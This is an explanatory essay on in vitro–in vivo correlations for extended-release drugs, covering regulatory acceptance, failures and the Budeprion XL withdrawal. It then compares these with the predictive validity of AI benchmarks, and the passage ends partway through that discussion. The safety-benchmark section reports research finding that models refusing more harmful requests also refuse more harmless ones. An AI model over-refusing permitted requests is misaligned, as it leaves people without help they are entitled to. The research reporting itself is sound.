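Most companies that submit a correlation do worse than AbbVie did. For *Applications of In Vitro–In Vivo Correlations in Generic Drug Development*, Kaur, Jiang and colleagues (2015) searched the FDA's databases for applications to sell generic oral extended-release products. They found only 14 with a correlation from January 1996 to December 2014. The FDA found 3 of the 14 correlations acceptable. One of the others was meant only to help the company design its product, so 3 out of 13 may be a fairer count. Only one of the three applications with an acceptable correlation contained enough information for reviewers to finish their bioequivalence review in the first round.

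Makers of new drugs have done somewhat better. Suarez-Sharp, Li and colleagues (2016) reported in *Regulatory Experience with In Vivo In Vitro Correlations (IVIVC) in New Drug Applications* that the acceptance rate over the previous decade was about 40% and that the number of correlations submitted each year was not increasing.

Two of the paper's co-authors gave more detail in talks in May 2017. *Biorelevant Dissolution Testing for In Vitro In vivo Correlation/Relationship (IVIVC/R) Development* (Li, 2017) gave the rate as 42% and referred to 53 correlations, so about 22 would have succeeded. *Challenges and Strategies in Establishing an In Vitro-In Vivo Link* (Seo, 2017) counted about 54 since 2008, or roughly six a year. These figures seem to describe largely the same submissions, so they don't independently confirm the 40%.

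The gap between generic and new drugs could be due to chance, since 14 applications is a small sample. It may also be real, because a company developing a new drug often tries several versions in people anyway, while several of the generic companies had given volunteers only one version of their own.

The FDA does not appear to have published a newer acceptance rate, but it still accepts individual correlations. Savkur (2026), in *High-Risk Drug Products and In Vivo Release*, describes an extended-release tablet whose maker moved production to a different site. The company had built a Level A correlation from four versions of the tablet with different amounts of the release-controlling polymer. The correlation predicted that three batches from the new site would give peak drug concentrations within 3% of those from an old-site batch, and the FDA did not require a human study. But Rege, who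 directs an FDA biopharmaceutics division, told the same workshop that dissolution tests still lacked correlation with what happens in the body.

Physiologically based models of the gut and liver have had a higher acceptance rate. Seo reported that 19 new-drug applications had used them for questions of this kind since 2009, and that the FDA found about 75% of the models acceptable. But companies submitted them as supporting evidence for many purposes, including limits on the size of drug particles. It is probably easier to get a model accepted as support for other evidence than as a replacement for a human study.

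### Tests that miss a difference in the body

One of the rejected generic applications appeared similar to the upadacitinib study. The company wanted to move production to another site without a new human study. According to Kaur and colleagues, it followed the usual procedure with slow-, medium- and fast-release versions, and assessed the prediction errors internally and externally.

The fast and slow versions had similar dissolution curves, but their Cmax and AUC differed markedly in people. More elaborate mathematics would not have helped, because a correlation predicts blood levels from dissolution, so two versions that dissolve alike must get the same prediction. If their true peaks were 6 and 4, the best single prediction would be 4.8, which is 20% too low for one and 20% too high for the other. The FDA found that the model could not predict the blood results accurately, and the company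 ran a human study to support the move.

A dissolution test that misses differences that matter in the body is more dangerous than an oversensitive one, because the company using it may sell bad batches. In Marroum's example of an oversensitive test, versions of a drug dissolved very differently but gave the same blood levels. A company relying on such a test may throw away good batches.

Other companies have run into the same problem. Li lists a rejected capsule whose versions showed no difference in release rate in the vessel. Its dissolution data and human data also came from different batches. Seo names insensitive dissolution methods and versions that are too similar among the common reasons for failure.

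One proposed remedy is to dissolve the tablets in a liquid that imitates the fluid in the stomach or intestine. Five of the 53 correlations that Li discusses used such a liquid, and the FDA accepted only one of them. The accepted correlation was for a capsule, and its largest internal error was 8.2% and its largest external error 8.4%. Five cases are too few to show whether these liquids help, especially as most of the faults in the other four were unrelated to the liquid. One company, for example, gave its drug with food, although food strongly affected absorption, and left out 4 of its 16 volunteers without an acceptable reason. Another added a term to its equation without reasonable justification.

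Unexplained terms of that kind can make a model fit the existing data without improving its predictions. Suarez-Sharp and colleagues warn companies against using too many adjustable constants and advise them to find out why a result was inconclusive.

### Correlations built to rescue a product

Another company submitted a Level A correlation to challenge a human bioequivalence study that its planned generic product had failed. It used two strengths of the product, treating the lower as the fast version and the higher as the slow version, instead of making slow and fast versions. Kaur and colleagues report that the two strengths dissolved alike, and that their dissolution depended on the test conditions. The FDA asked for either a correlation based on versions with different release rates or another human study. The company chose the human study, and the product passed.

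The company may have been right about its product, since a bioequivalence study can fail by chance, particularly if it has few volunteers. But the correlation didn't support the company's case, because it was built from two strengths whose dissolution results barely differed. Even a sound correlation would be an awkward basis for disputing a human study, because the reason to trust a correlation is that it has matched human results.

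Several other applicants tried to avoid making new versions. Two each built a correlation from their own product and the brand-name product it copied. Each pair was bioequivalent, so it could not show how a change in release rate affects blood levels, and neither company tested its prediction errors. A third applicant used the brand-name maker's correlation, taken from public approval documents, to support a request to vary almost every inactive ingredient from batch to batch. A fourth relied on correlations in published articles. The FDA rejected all of these attempts, partly because it treats a correlation as specific to one formulation.

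Some faults were in the paperwork. The most common, according to Kaur and colleagues, was that companies submitted only a summary of the correlation and sent the full report when the FDA asked for it. Li describes an application with no human or dissolution data, no model files and no study report. A reviewer can't accept a correlation without seeing the data, but a rejection for that reason is not evidence that the dissolution test predicted badly.

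### The attempts that regulators never see

The acceptance rates cover only the correlations that companies submitted, and nobody has a count of all the attempts. The FDA's error limits are public, so a company can check its correlation against them before applying. If the errors are far above the limits, the company has little reason to submit the correlation and can run a bioequivalence study instead. Probably fewer than 40% of all attempts would therefore meet the FDA's standard.

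Companies also use some good correlations only internally. *A survey on IVIVC/IVIVR development in the pharmaceutical industry* (Crison, Mueller-Zsigmondy and colleagues, 2017) collected answers from ten drug companies and three European agencies between 2014 and 2016. Most of the companies thought correlations were important throughout development, but seemed to underuse them in applications to regulators. Scientists mainly used successful models to design products and understand how they worked. A model can be useful for this without being accurate enough to replace a human study, so these internal successes don't show that many more correlations would have passed.

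The two main obstacles in the survey were a lack of suitable human data and uncertainty about what regulators would accept. Seo adds cost, time, a shortage of expertise, ethical considerations and the low acceptance rate itself. A company has to pay for a human study of several versions before it knows whether the correlation will work, and if the correlation fails, it may have to pay for a bioequivalence study as well.

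Some correlations rejected for poor paperwork may have predicted well, which would bias the figures in the opposite direction. Without the prediction errors for every submission, it is impossible to say how far these effects cancel out. The acceptance rate also does not measure how accurate the accepted correlations later prove to be. Once the FDA grants a biowaiver, the company skips the study that would have tested the prediction.

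## When the bench test can stand in, and where permission stops

Regulators decide in advance which predictions a company may use to obtain a biowaiver. Their rules depend mainly on whether release from the tablet controls absorption and how closely the new tablet resembles ones that volunteers have already taken.

### Release has to be the slowest step

EMA's *Guideline on the pharmacokinetic and clinical evaluation of modified release dosage forms* (2014) calls it "self-evident" that a correlation is likely only when the formulation controls how fast the drug appears in the blood. This is because a drug molecule has to leave the tablet and then cross the gut wall, and the average time it takes to reach the blood is the sum of the average times for the two steps.

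Suppose a drug molecule spends an average of 6 hours in an extended-release tablet and half an hour crossing the gut wall, or 6.5 hours in all. If a manufacturing change doubles the release time, the total rises to 12.5 hours, an increase of 92%. Now suppose an ordinary tablet releases its drug in 15 minutes on average, and the drug takes 2 hours to cross the wall. Doubling the release time raises the total from 2.25 hours to 2.5, or only 11%. The dissolution test would show the release time doubling in both cases, but the change in blood levels would be large only in the first.

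Makers of extended-release tablets deliberately slow the release until it limits absorption, as Qiu pointed out at a workshop that the FDA co-hosted in April 2026. This makes a link between dissolution in the test vessel and absorption in the body more likely and more useful.

Release can be the slowest step in an ordinary tablet too, if the drug is hard to dissolve. Savkur, an FDA biologist giving personal views at the same workshop, described a drug whose crystals barely dissolve. Its maker melts the drug into a more soluble, non-crystalline form and presses that into tablets. The blood level then peaks within an hour or two. Four batches of different hardness gave different peaks but almost the same total exposure. The company had proposed to pass any batch that was at least 80% dissolved after 30 minutes. A multiple Level C correlation predicted that a batch at that limit would not be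 bioequivalent to the intended product, but that one that was 85% dissolved would be.

### When the gut stops absorbing

An extended-release tablet spends hours moving through the gut, which absorbs some drugs better in some parts than in others. Qiu described a tablet designed to be absorbed over 12 hours, which its developers made in three versions. Release went on for many hours in the test vessel, but in people absorption stopped after 4 to 5 hours. The volunteers absorbed less than 30% as much drug as from an immediate-release product.

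The drug was the sodium salt of a weak acid. The salt dissolves, but it tends to turn back into the acid, and only about 0.15 mg of the acid can dissolve in a litre of liquid. The drug crossed the gut wall easily while it stayed dissolved, so it was absorbed well in the small intestine. By the time the tablet reached the colon, too little of the drug was dissolved. The size of the loss is plausible, since a tablet that released its dose evenly over 12 hours would have released only about 38% of it after four and a half hours.

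An ordinary dissolution test doesn't reproduce the move into the colon, because the tablet stays in the same liquid throughout. Faster or slower release would still have affected how much drug the volunteers absorbed, but mainly by changing how much came out before the cut-off. EMA allows a company to include such a cut-off time in its correlation if it can justify the time from what it knows about the drug and the gut.

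The developers instead changed the tablet by adding an ingredient that stopped the salt from turning back into the acid, so the drug stayed dissolved in the colon. Absorption then lasted more than 12 hours and reached about 90% of that from the immediate-release product.

Absorption slowed after about nine hours, as the tablet moved through the first part of the colon. A test with the paddle turning at a constant 100 revolutions a minute reproduced absorption up to that point but not the slowdown. According to Qiu, the scientists could match the whole curve either by cutting the paddle speed to 25 revolutions a minute after nine and a half hours, or by keeping the speed constant and representing the gut in a mathematical model.

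Slowing the paddle reproduces the result but not its cause. It should work for later tablets that reach the colon at the same time and behave the same way there. But if a new version kept less of the drug dissolved in the colon, the slower paddle might not show it.

### Too little discrimination, or too much

Even when release is the slowest step, the dissolution test has to respond to the right differences between tablets. A test is under-discriminating if it gives similar results for tablets that behave differently in people, and over-discriminating if it shows differences that have no effect in people. A single test can have both faults. Qiu gives an example of a test that ranked the versions correctly but exaggerated some gaps between them and understated others.

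Qiu's fullest example is the narrow-therapeutic-index tablet whose correlation passed both internal and external tests. Its drug enters the blood over about 20 hours. In the company's first dissolution method, the tablet released the drug more slowly than it did in the body, and the method did not clearly distinguish between versions. The relationship between dissolution and absorption also varied from version to version, so one equation could not cover them all. The scientists then studied how the tablet worked and developed a second method, which produced the correlation that passed.

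The tablet contains a polymer that swells into a gel when wet. Drug can escape by diffusing through the gel, or the gel can wear away and take the drug with it. The scientists measured both the drug and the polymer in the liquid to find out which was happening. In the curves they fitted to the first method's results, about 34% of the drug was in the liquid after ten hours but only 16% of the polymer, which means much of the drug was leaving without the gel. Drug release also slowed in proportion to the square root of time, as is typical of diffusion, because the drug nearest the surface leaves first and the rest has further to travel. With the second method, both drug and polymer were around 70% released after ten hours and both rose in nearly straight lines, because the drug was coming out as the gel eroded.

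The company used the second method to support site changes, to develop a new strength, and to justify pass limits wider than the usual 10% either side of the average. The correlation predicted that the fastest and slowest batches within those limits would differ by 19.8% in AUC and 11.3% in Cmax. The FDA allows a maximum difference of 20%, so the limits were almost as wide as they could be.

After more than 100 successful commercial batches, the dissolution results began to drift and eventually fell outside even these wide limits. Investigators found that important properties of the polymer had changed, and the company introduced extra controls on it. According to Qiu, the first method would not have detected the change because it measured mostly diffusion, which depends less on the polymer.

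Routine testing would have given the company no reason to suspect the first method, because batches would have kept passing. Qiu gives no blood levels for the drifting batches, so this case doesn't show how much the drift would have affected patients. But the limits already allowed nearly the largest difference the FDA accepts, and a batch outside them could have exceeded it.

### What a correlation lets a company change

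The FDA grades manufacturing changes by size. A correlation is most valuable for Level 3 changes, the largest, which would otherwise call for a human study. A company can change more if it has more evidence for its correlation.

| Evidence for the correlation | Level 3 changes for which the FDA will probably waive a human study |
|---|---|
| Two versions of the tablet | A new manufacturing site; changes to ingredients that do not control release, short of removing or replacing one completely |
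| Three versions, or two and a successful external test | The changes above, plus new processes, complete removal or replacement of an ingredient that does not control release, and changes to ingredients that do |
| Narrow-therapeutic-index drug: at least two versions and a successful external test | New processes, complete removal or replacement of an ingredient that does not control release, and changes to ingredients that do |
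| One version, if dissolution does not depend on the test conditions | The same kinds of change, with dissolution tests in three additional liquids |

In each case, the company predicts Cmax and AUC for the changed tablet and for a reference product. The predicted averages may differ by no more than 20%. If the company wants approval for a new, lower strength, the limit is 10%.

A model that always predicts 8% too high can still do this job well, because the same error affects both predictions and largely cancels out. A model that underestimates the effect of dissolution is more dangerous. A company using the model in the invented example of the error limits would have concluded that the peak fell by well under 20%, when it actually fell by 30%. The limits on prediction error exist partly to rule out such models.

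Changes to the ingredients that control release must also stay within the range that the company has studied. Upadacitinib's makers tested tablets with between 10% and 35% of the controlling polymer, so their correlation could cover a tablet with 25% but not one with 40%. EMA's rule against extrapolation is broader, covering both biowaivers and pass limits. Ruling out extrapolation is sensible because a good fit between 10% and 35% is not evidence that the gel behaves the same way at 40%.

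The FDA also lists four situations in which it does not recommend using a correlation at all:

- The new formulation releases the drug by a different mechanism.
- The dose is higher or lower than those that clinical trials have shown to be safe and effective.
- The product belongs to another company, even if it releases the drug by the same mechanism.
- The company is changing an ingredient that does not control release but may significantly affect absorption.

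The second exclusion would apply even if the correlation were perfect, because a model that predicts the blood level from a new dose cannot show whether that level is safe. The fourth exclusion follows from the slowest-step condition. An ingredient that changes how the drug crosses the gut wall may change the blood curve without changing the dissolution curve.

### Why a correlation cannot be borrowed

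The exclusion of other companies' products is perhaps the hardest to accept. If a brand-name company has shown how a drug's dissolution relates to its absorption, it seems wasteful for a generic company to repeat the work.

Kaur and colleagues report that in one of the rejected generic applications, the company's product and the bioequivalent brand-name product needed different equations to calculate absorption from dissolution. Two tablets can produce the same blood levels even though they dissolve differently in the test vessel, and in that case the equation for one gives wrong results for the other.

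Qiu's comparison of tablet designs helps to explain this. An osmotic pump draws in water, and the resulting pressure pushes the drug out. It releases drug at a similar rate in the vessel and the body, and the liquid and stirring speed have little effect on it. A tablet made from a water-swelling polymer is very sensitive to the liquid and stirring speed, and tends to release drug more slowly in the vessel than in the body. If a generic company applied an equation from an osmotic pump to its polymer tablet, the equation would not correct for the slower release in the vessel, so it would predict absorption that was too slow.

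Nifedipine shows how much the design matters. According to Savkur, osmotic pumps and polymer tablets of the drug give different blood concentration curves at the same dose.

A correlation from a journal article has the same problem. One generic company relied on published correlations to argue that variations in a coating did not matter. The FDA told it to run its own study, with at least two new versions that differed enough in release rate from its original product. The three generic correlations that the FDA accepted in Kaur and colleagues' list had modest purposes. One supported waivers for lower strengths, one covered variation between batches, and one justified new pass limits. For the new limits, the company had tested slow, medium and fast versions of its product in people. It converted the proposed limits into predicted Cmax and AUC, and the FDA confirmed that tablets at those limits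 would be bioequivalent.

### A site change, and products that still need human studies

The site change that Savkur presented in 2026 was well within these rules. The company had built its correlation on the higher strength of an extended-release tablet and applied it to the lower strength. The drug dissolved easily, so the tablet's polymer controlled the release rate. For three batches from the new site, predicted Cmax ranged from 1.2% below to 2.7% above that for the old-site batch, and predicted AUC was 1.0% to 1.9% higher.

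These predictions were so close because the tablets dissolved almost identically. The FDA compares dissolution curves with a similarity factor, *f*2, which is 100 for identical curves and about 50 for curves that typically differ by 10 percentage points. The new batches scored between 83 and 90, so their curves typically differed by one or two points. Almost any reasonable model would have predicted similar blood levels from such similar curves.

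The correlation was useful instead as evidence that the dissolution test could detect a change in release that mattered. The versions used to build it had dissolved differently, and their peak drug levels in people followed the same order. Without that evidence, the matching curves from the new site might have meant only that the test was too insensitive to show a difference.

Savkur counts extended-release products in general as high-risk, because small changes in the formulation can greatly affect blood levels. Human studies remain the default for the very high-risk group. This group includes drugs with a narrow therapeutic index, but a serious safety warning, an unprecedented technology, or a sensitive release mechanism such as an osmotic pump can also put a product there.

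Osmotic pumps are included here, even though they release drug at similar rates in the test vessel and the body, because a regulator also has to consider how easily manufacturing can go wrong and what happens if it does. A dissolution test may predict a product's behaviour well on average and still not protect patients enough if a rare fault would be serious.

### Modelling the gut to go further

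An ordinary correlation uses one equation to relate dissolution in the vessel to drug levels in the blood, while a physiologically based model calculates the stages in between. It takes dissolution results from the vessel as input and represents the gut as a series of segments, each with its own fluid and acidity. For each segment, it calculates how much drug dissolves, comes back out of solution and crosses the gut wall. It then follows the drug through the liver and the rest of the body to predict its concentration in the blood over time.

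An analyst can use such a model to test the effect of changing the stomach's acidity, adding a meal or moving the tablet through the gut faster, which an ordinary correlation can't show. Savkur suggests using these models for other doses and formulations, for children and older people, and for patients with gut diseases, and says that they can predict performance outside the tested range. They can also help a company map a "safe space", the range of dissolution curves that should give bioequivalent blood levels.

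*Quality Control Dissolution Data Is Biopredictive for a Modified Release Ropinirole Formulation* applies the approach to a three-layer tablet that releases ropinirole, a drug for Parkinson's disease, over 24 hours. The researchers put the manufacturer's routine dissolution curves directly into their model of the tablet and concluded that these curves could predict what happened in the body. The tablet was a favourable case because it dissolved similarly in every liquid except strong acid. The researchers also had to assume standard test conditions because the published documents did not detail the method.

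A physiologically based model can cover a wider range than an ordinary correlation, but it needs many more assumptions, and an error in one of them may not show up until someone uses the model for a new situation. EMA therefore wants enough experimental data to support each stage, from absorption to elimination. It also expects the model to predict blood levels from the fast-acting reference dose as well as from the extended-release tablets. A model that failed on the reference dose would probably be wrong about how the body handles the drug, even if it was right about the tablet. EMA's ban on extrapolation has no exception for these models. Judging by Savkur's talk, the FDA seems more open to using them outside the tested range.

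### The rules in 2026

The FDA's 1997 guidance is still the basis for correlations in the United States, and Savkur's slides cite it for the different levels. The FDA's *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026), its advice to generic companies, still lists correlations among the accepted ways to establish bioequivalence. US regulations rank these methods by accuracy, sensitivity and reproducibility. A laboratory test that predicts blood levels ranks second, below measuring blood levels in people and above comparing the clinical effects of two products. A dissolution test without a correlation ranks last, with other laboratory comparisons.

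In Europe, EMA's *Pharmacokinetic and clinical evaluation of modified-release dosage forms* still lists the guideline that took effect in June 2015. EMA generally requires a validated Level A correlation for a biowaiver, but the FDA may also accept a multiple Level C correlation.

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators agree common standards, has a newer bioequivalence guideline, M13A, that covers only immediate-release products. The FDA (2024) has been revising its advice on some of those products to match, but M13A does not change the European or American rules for extended-release tablets.

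### Budeprion XL, and a dose that nobody had tested

Regulators have sometimes waived human studies of extended-release tablets without any correlation. The best-known case that went wrong is Budeprion XL 300 mg, a generic version of the antidepressant Wellbutrin XL. Impax made it and Teva sold it. The FDA approved it in December 2006 based on human studies of the 150 mg tablet.

The active ingredient, bupropion, can cause seizures at higher doses, and the FDA did not want healthy volunteers to take 300 mg. Under FDA's *Draft Guidance on Bupropion Hydrochloride*, a company could skip the 300 mg study if its 150 mg tablet was bioequivalent to the brand, the two strengths contained their ingredients in similar proportions, and all strengths gave acceptable dissolution results. This meant extrapolating from one strength to another, supported by dissolution tests. An IVIVC was not among the conditions,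 so the extrapolation's failure was not the failure of a validated correlation.

FDA's *Review of Therapeutic Equivalence*, from April 2008, reports that the 150 mg tablet's average AUC was 98% of the brand's in fasting volunteers and 108% after food. Its average Cmax was 89% of the brand's when fasting and 110% after food. To count as bioequivalent, a product's whole 90% confidence interval, the range of plausible values for the true ratio, must lie between 80% and 125%. The tablet only just passed, because its interval for Cmax in fasting volunteers ran from 80.3% to 98.2%.

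This is stricter in one respect than the FDA's rule for correlations, which compares predicted averages without a confidence interval. A predicted peak 20% below the reference can qualify for a biowaiver, but the same difference measured in a human study would always fail, because part of the interval would be below 80%.

The blood level from the generic 150 mg tablet also peaked sooner, after 2 to 3 hours compared with 5 to 6 for the brand. The FDA had no limit for the time of the peak and did not consider the gap clinically significant. The generic controlled release with a matrix and the brand with a membrane. The Medical Letter's *In Brief* (2012) mentions an independent dissolution test from 2007 that found faster early release from the generic.

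In the first half of 2007, the FDA received 85 reports from patients who had problems after switching from the brand-name antidepressant to Budeprion XL 300 mg. In 78 of the reports, the antidepressant had become less effective. More than half of the patients who switched back reported an improvement.

In 2008 the FDA explained the complaints by saying that depression often returns even when treatment continues. Trials had found that 5% to 8% of patients relapsed within about a month while still taking an effective drug. If 10,000 people switched in a month, 500 to 800 of them would get worse anyway, and hundreds of thousands had switched. This may well explain many of the complaints, but it could not show that the 300 mg tablet was equivalent. For that, the FDA relied on its expectation that bupropion would behave the same way at 150 mg and 300 mg.

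The agency later found that the complaints seemed to be linked to the Impax/Teva product in particular. It asked the companies to test the 300 mg tablet and to include patients who had complained. They started a study but stopped in late 2011, saying they could not recruit enough of those patients. The FDA had already decided in 2010 to sponsor its own study, with 24 healthy volunteers. According to the FDA's *Bupropion Hydrochloride Extended-Release 300 mg Bioequivalence Studies* (2013), the results arrived in August 2012 and showed that the generic did not release bupropion into the blood at the same rate or to the same extent as the brand.

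On 27 September the FDA asked Impax to take the tablet off the market, and three days later Impax asked the agency to withdraw its approval (FDA, *Impax Laboratories, Inc.; Withdrawal of Approval of Bupropion Hydrochloride Extended-Release Tablets*, 2013). The tablet had been approved for almost six years. The 150 mg version stayed on sale.

Gaffney (2013) reported in *In Response to Bioequivalence Concerns, FDA Reissues Standards for Popular Antidepressant* that the FDA at first thought the fault might lie in this product's formulation. The FDA had approved 300 mg generics from four other companies in the same way, and it asked all four for new studies. Three of the products were equivalent to the brand, but Watson's was not, and the company agreed to withdraw it. The extrapolation had therefore given the wrong answer for two of the five products.

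Tablets of different sizes can release drug at different rates even when their ingredients are in similar proportions. If a tablet keeps its shape but doubles in volume, its surface grows by only about 59%, leaving less surface for each milligram of drug. The effect depends on the tablet's design, so a generic and a brand that match at one size may not match at another. Comparing dissolution curves can reveal such a difference only if the test is sensitive to it, and the waiver conditions did not require evidence from people that it was.

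The FDA may approve new strengths below the highest one based on a correlation, but its guidance doesn't provide for approving higher strengths this way. Kaur and colleagues list a generic drug application in which the applicant tried to use a correlation to avoid studying higher strengths, and the FDA did not accept it.

In March 2013 the FDA replaced its bupropion guidance and stopped accepting studies of the 150 mg tablet as grounds for approving the 300 mg one. Its general advice in 2026 is to study the highest strength a company plans to sell. If that strength is unsafe for healthy volunteers, the FDA allows a study of a lower one but also suggests testing the highest strength in patients who have the condition the drug treats.

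## What benchmark scores have predicted outside the benchmark

The FDA learned that a 300 mg bupropion tablet was not equivalent to the brand-name version only when it measured the drug in volunteers' blood. The corresponding check for an AI benchmark is to compare its scores with what happens when people use the models. This is slow and expensive, so researchers have more often compared benchmark scores with scores on other benchmarks or on hidden tasks of the same kind. These comparisons are weaker evidence about deployment, but a benchmark that can't predict results on a similar test is unlikely to predict behaviour in deployment.

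### Scores on other benchmarks

Artificial Analysis runs a fixed set of benchmarks on each new model and publishes the scores on a public leaderboard. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, took a snapshot of the leaderboard on 6 July 2026 and kept 421 model configurations and 12 benchmarks. A configuration is one model at one setting for how much it reasons before answering, so the same model can appear several times. Eight of the benchmarks test abilities such as academic knowledge, scientific programming and following instructions. The other four, which Zhu calls economic, imitate paid professional work or tasks that take many steps and several tools.

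Zhu measured agreement between benchmarks with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Only 96 of the configurations had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Among those, the average correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79, and every pair had a positive correlation. The economic benchmarks correlated almost as strongly with the academic ones as with each other.

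Scores on one benchmark therefore predict scores on another well. Zhu also hid each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the variation between models, and a more elaborate summary accounted for 81%. The eleven always included the other three economic benchmarks, which improved the prediction because they are closely related to the hidden one.

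Factor analysis looks for a few underlying quantities that could explain why many scores rise and fall together. Zhu found one dominant factor, which accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared. A model's release date alone explained about half of the differences in this factor, which is a reason not to equate it with general ability. Newer models tend to beat older ones at nearly everything, so scores on any two tests that pick up this progress will be correlated when the models span several generations. After Zhu adjusted the scores for release date, the factor's share fell to 59.6%, but the size of that drop is very uncertain, and the data are compatible with no drop.

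Agreement across generations is less helpful to a buyer, who usually chooses between models on sale at the same time. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives an example from the Epoch Capabilities Index, the research group Epoch AI's combined scale for many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but on software engineering alone Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. A company that used the overall index to choose between them for a programming assistant would have picked the model with the lower software engineering score.

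Zhu's data contain no outcome from outside the leaderboard, as Zhu acknowledges. The equivalent for tablets would be dissolving the same tablets in twelve different vessels and finding that the results agreed. That would be worth knowing, but it would include no measurement of drug release in the body.

### Safety benchmarks that share a name

Safety benchmarks agree with each other much less than capability benchmarks do. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks. They labelled each benchmark with the concept its creators wanted to measure, such as reasoning, refusal or bias. They then excluded four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four whose rankings depended on how models formatted their answers.

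If benchmark labels such as "reasoning" and "knowledge" refer to different abilities, two benchmarks with the same label should rank the models more similarly than two with different labels. Capability benchmarks with the same label usually did rank the models similarly, but no more so than benchmarks with different labels. For instance, reasoning benchmarks ranked the models much as knowledge benchmarks did, which fits Zhu's single factor.

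Many safety benchmarks did not meet even the first condition. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, correlations between benchmarks with the same label varied widely and were often close to zero or negative. A model could rank near the top of one refusal benchmark and well down another.

The scoring method often mattered more to how a benchmark ranked models than what the benchmark was supposed to measure. Benchmarks in which an AI judge marks free-text answers tended to rank models alike, even when they were meant to measure different things. When Desai and colleagues estimated the effects of format and concept together, a shared format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept.

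Accuracy on BBQ, a widely reported bias benchmark, correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ question, the model learns only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and has to say who is strong. The right answer is that there is no way to know. A model might answer "John" because it has absorbed a stereotype or because it reasons badly. A developer whose new model did better on BBQ might therefore have improved the model's reasoning without changing its biases. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models.

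Desai and colleagues point out that safety may consist of many separate things, in which case even sound benchmarks could agree only weakly. The benchmarks also produced some of the results their designers intended. Models that refused more of the harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, which is the problem over-refusal benchmarks are meant to detect. But if safety is many separate things, a good score on one refusal benchmark is evidence about little beyond the requests in that benchmark.

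### Hidden tasks of the same kind

A 2025 competition tested whether a public ranking would hold on tasks the competitors had not seen. It used AssetOpsBench, IBM's benchmark for maintaining industrial equipment such as chillers. The tasks include diagnosing faults and writing work orders. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026), in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge*, report that 149 teams registered but only 24 named teams got a public score above zero.

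Every team had to use the same language model, Llama 3 70B, so the rankings compare the teams' code rather than AI models. In the planning track, teams rewrote the instructions the model followed to draw up a plan. In the execution track, they rewrote the code that carried out the plan. They could submit up to 50 attempts and see how each scored on 11 public tasks. The organisers then ran each team's best-scoring entry on 11 hidden tasks involving types of equipment the public tasks did not cover.

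| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 20 | 13 |
| Average public score | 54.0 | 54.6 |
| Average hidden score | 42.7 | 53.2 |
| Rank correlation, public and hidden | 0.69 | −0.13 |

In planning, the public ranking predicted the hidden one fairly well, although scores fell by 11 points on average. Some fall is normal when organisers pick each team's best attempt, because the highest of many scores is partly due to luck.

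In execution, the public leader went from 8 tasks out of 11 on the public set to 5 on the hidden set, while two other teams went from 5 to 7. Patel and colleagues conclude that public execution scores carried no information about hidden performance, which is too strong a conclusion to draw from 13 teams. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same first author, gives a 95% confidence interval for the correlation of roughly −0.64 to +0.45 and calls the result only suggestive. The data are consistent with a true correlation of 0.4, but also with one of −0.6, which would mean that teams with higher public scores tended to do worse on the hidden tasks.

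There were also only 11 tasks. If a team's code could solve 55% of all tasks of this kind, its score on a random set of 11 would have a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. The 13 execution teams had only five different public scores between them, so luck could easily have reordered them. The result is better evidence that 11 tasks are too few to rank 13 teams than that such rankings never carry over.

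Even the official ranking depended on details of the scoring. One component was scored from 0 to 1 and the others from 0 to 100, so it had almost no effect. Putting it on the same scale would have swapped first and second place. Patel and colleagues tried 80 combinations of weights and scales, and the official winner came first in only 44% of them.

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* proposes that leaderboards reward agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools, for keeping their rank on unfamiliar tasks as well as for a high average. It suggests checking this by holding some tasks back, ranking agents on one kind of equipment and testing them on another, and rewording tasks without changing their meaning. The paper calls this predictive validity, but the outcome it predicts is rank on new test tasks, whereas the outcome in Scannell and colleagues' definition for drugs was usefulness in patients.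 The checks would detect a benchmark that rewards narrow tuning, but an agent could pass all of them and still fail at a factory whose staff described faults badly. The paper also acknowledges that the existing evidence is too limited to confirm its position.

### What the ImageNet retest found

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test images for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs on which researchers had compared image-recognition models for years, and for CIFAR-10, another set of images. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, then ran existing models on the new images. The models' rankings stayed largely the same. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* nevertheless cites the experiment as the classic demonstration that rankings deteriorate when test data change modestly.

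All the models were less accurate on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet, but their order was "almost exactly preserved". Each extra point of accuracy on the old images corresponded to more than one extra point on the new ones. The later models lost the least, whereas they should have lost the most if researchers had merely been tuning their models to the old test. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop to slightly harder images.

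This is the best historical evidence for using benchmarks to rank models, although it covers a narrow case. Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, points out that the new images were a fresh and harder sample of the same task. The result doesn't cover leaked answers, tests on which most models already score near the maximum, or companies that train for a test to different degrees. If only one of two companies trains its model on questions like those in a benchmark, that model may rank above its rival on the benchmark but below it everywhere else.

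Ranking models correctly may also not be enough to support a decision, just as ranking formulations correctly is not enough for a biowaiver. For example, a hospital could know that one model makes fewer mistakes than another without knowing whether either makes few enough for its purposes.

### Work that somebody has to accept

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model writes a patch (a proposed change to the code), which counts as correct if it passes the benchmark's automated tests. In an actual project, one of the people who maintain the code would also have to accept the patch.

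METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured how often maintainers would accept AI-written patches. It asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 of them without telling them who or what had written each one. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of these, so some of their decisions were a matter of taste or chance.

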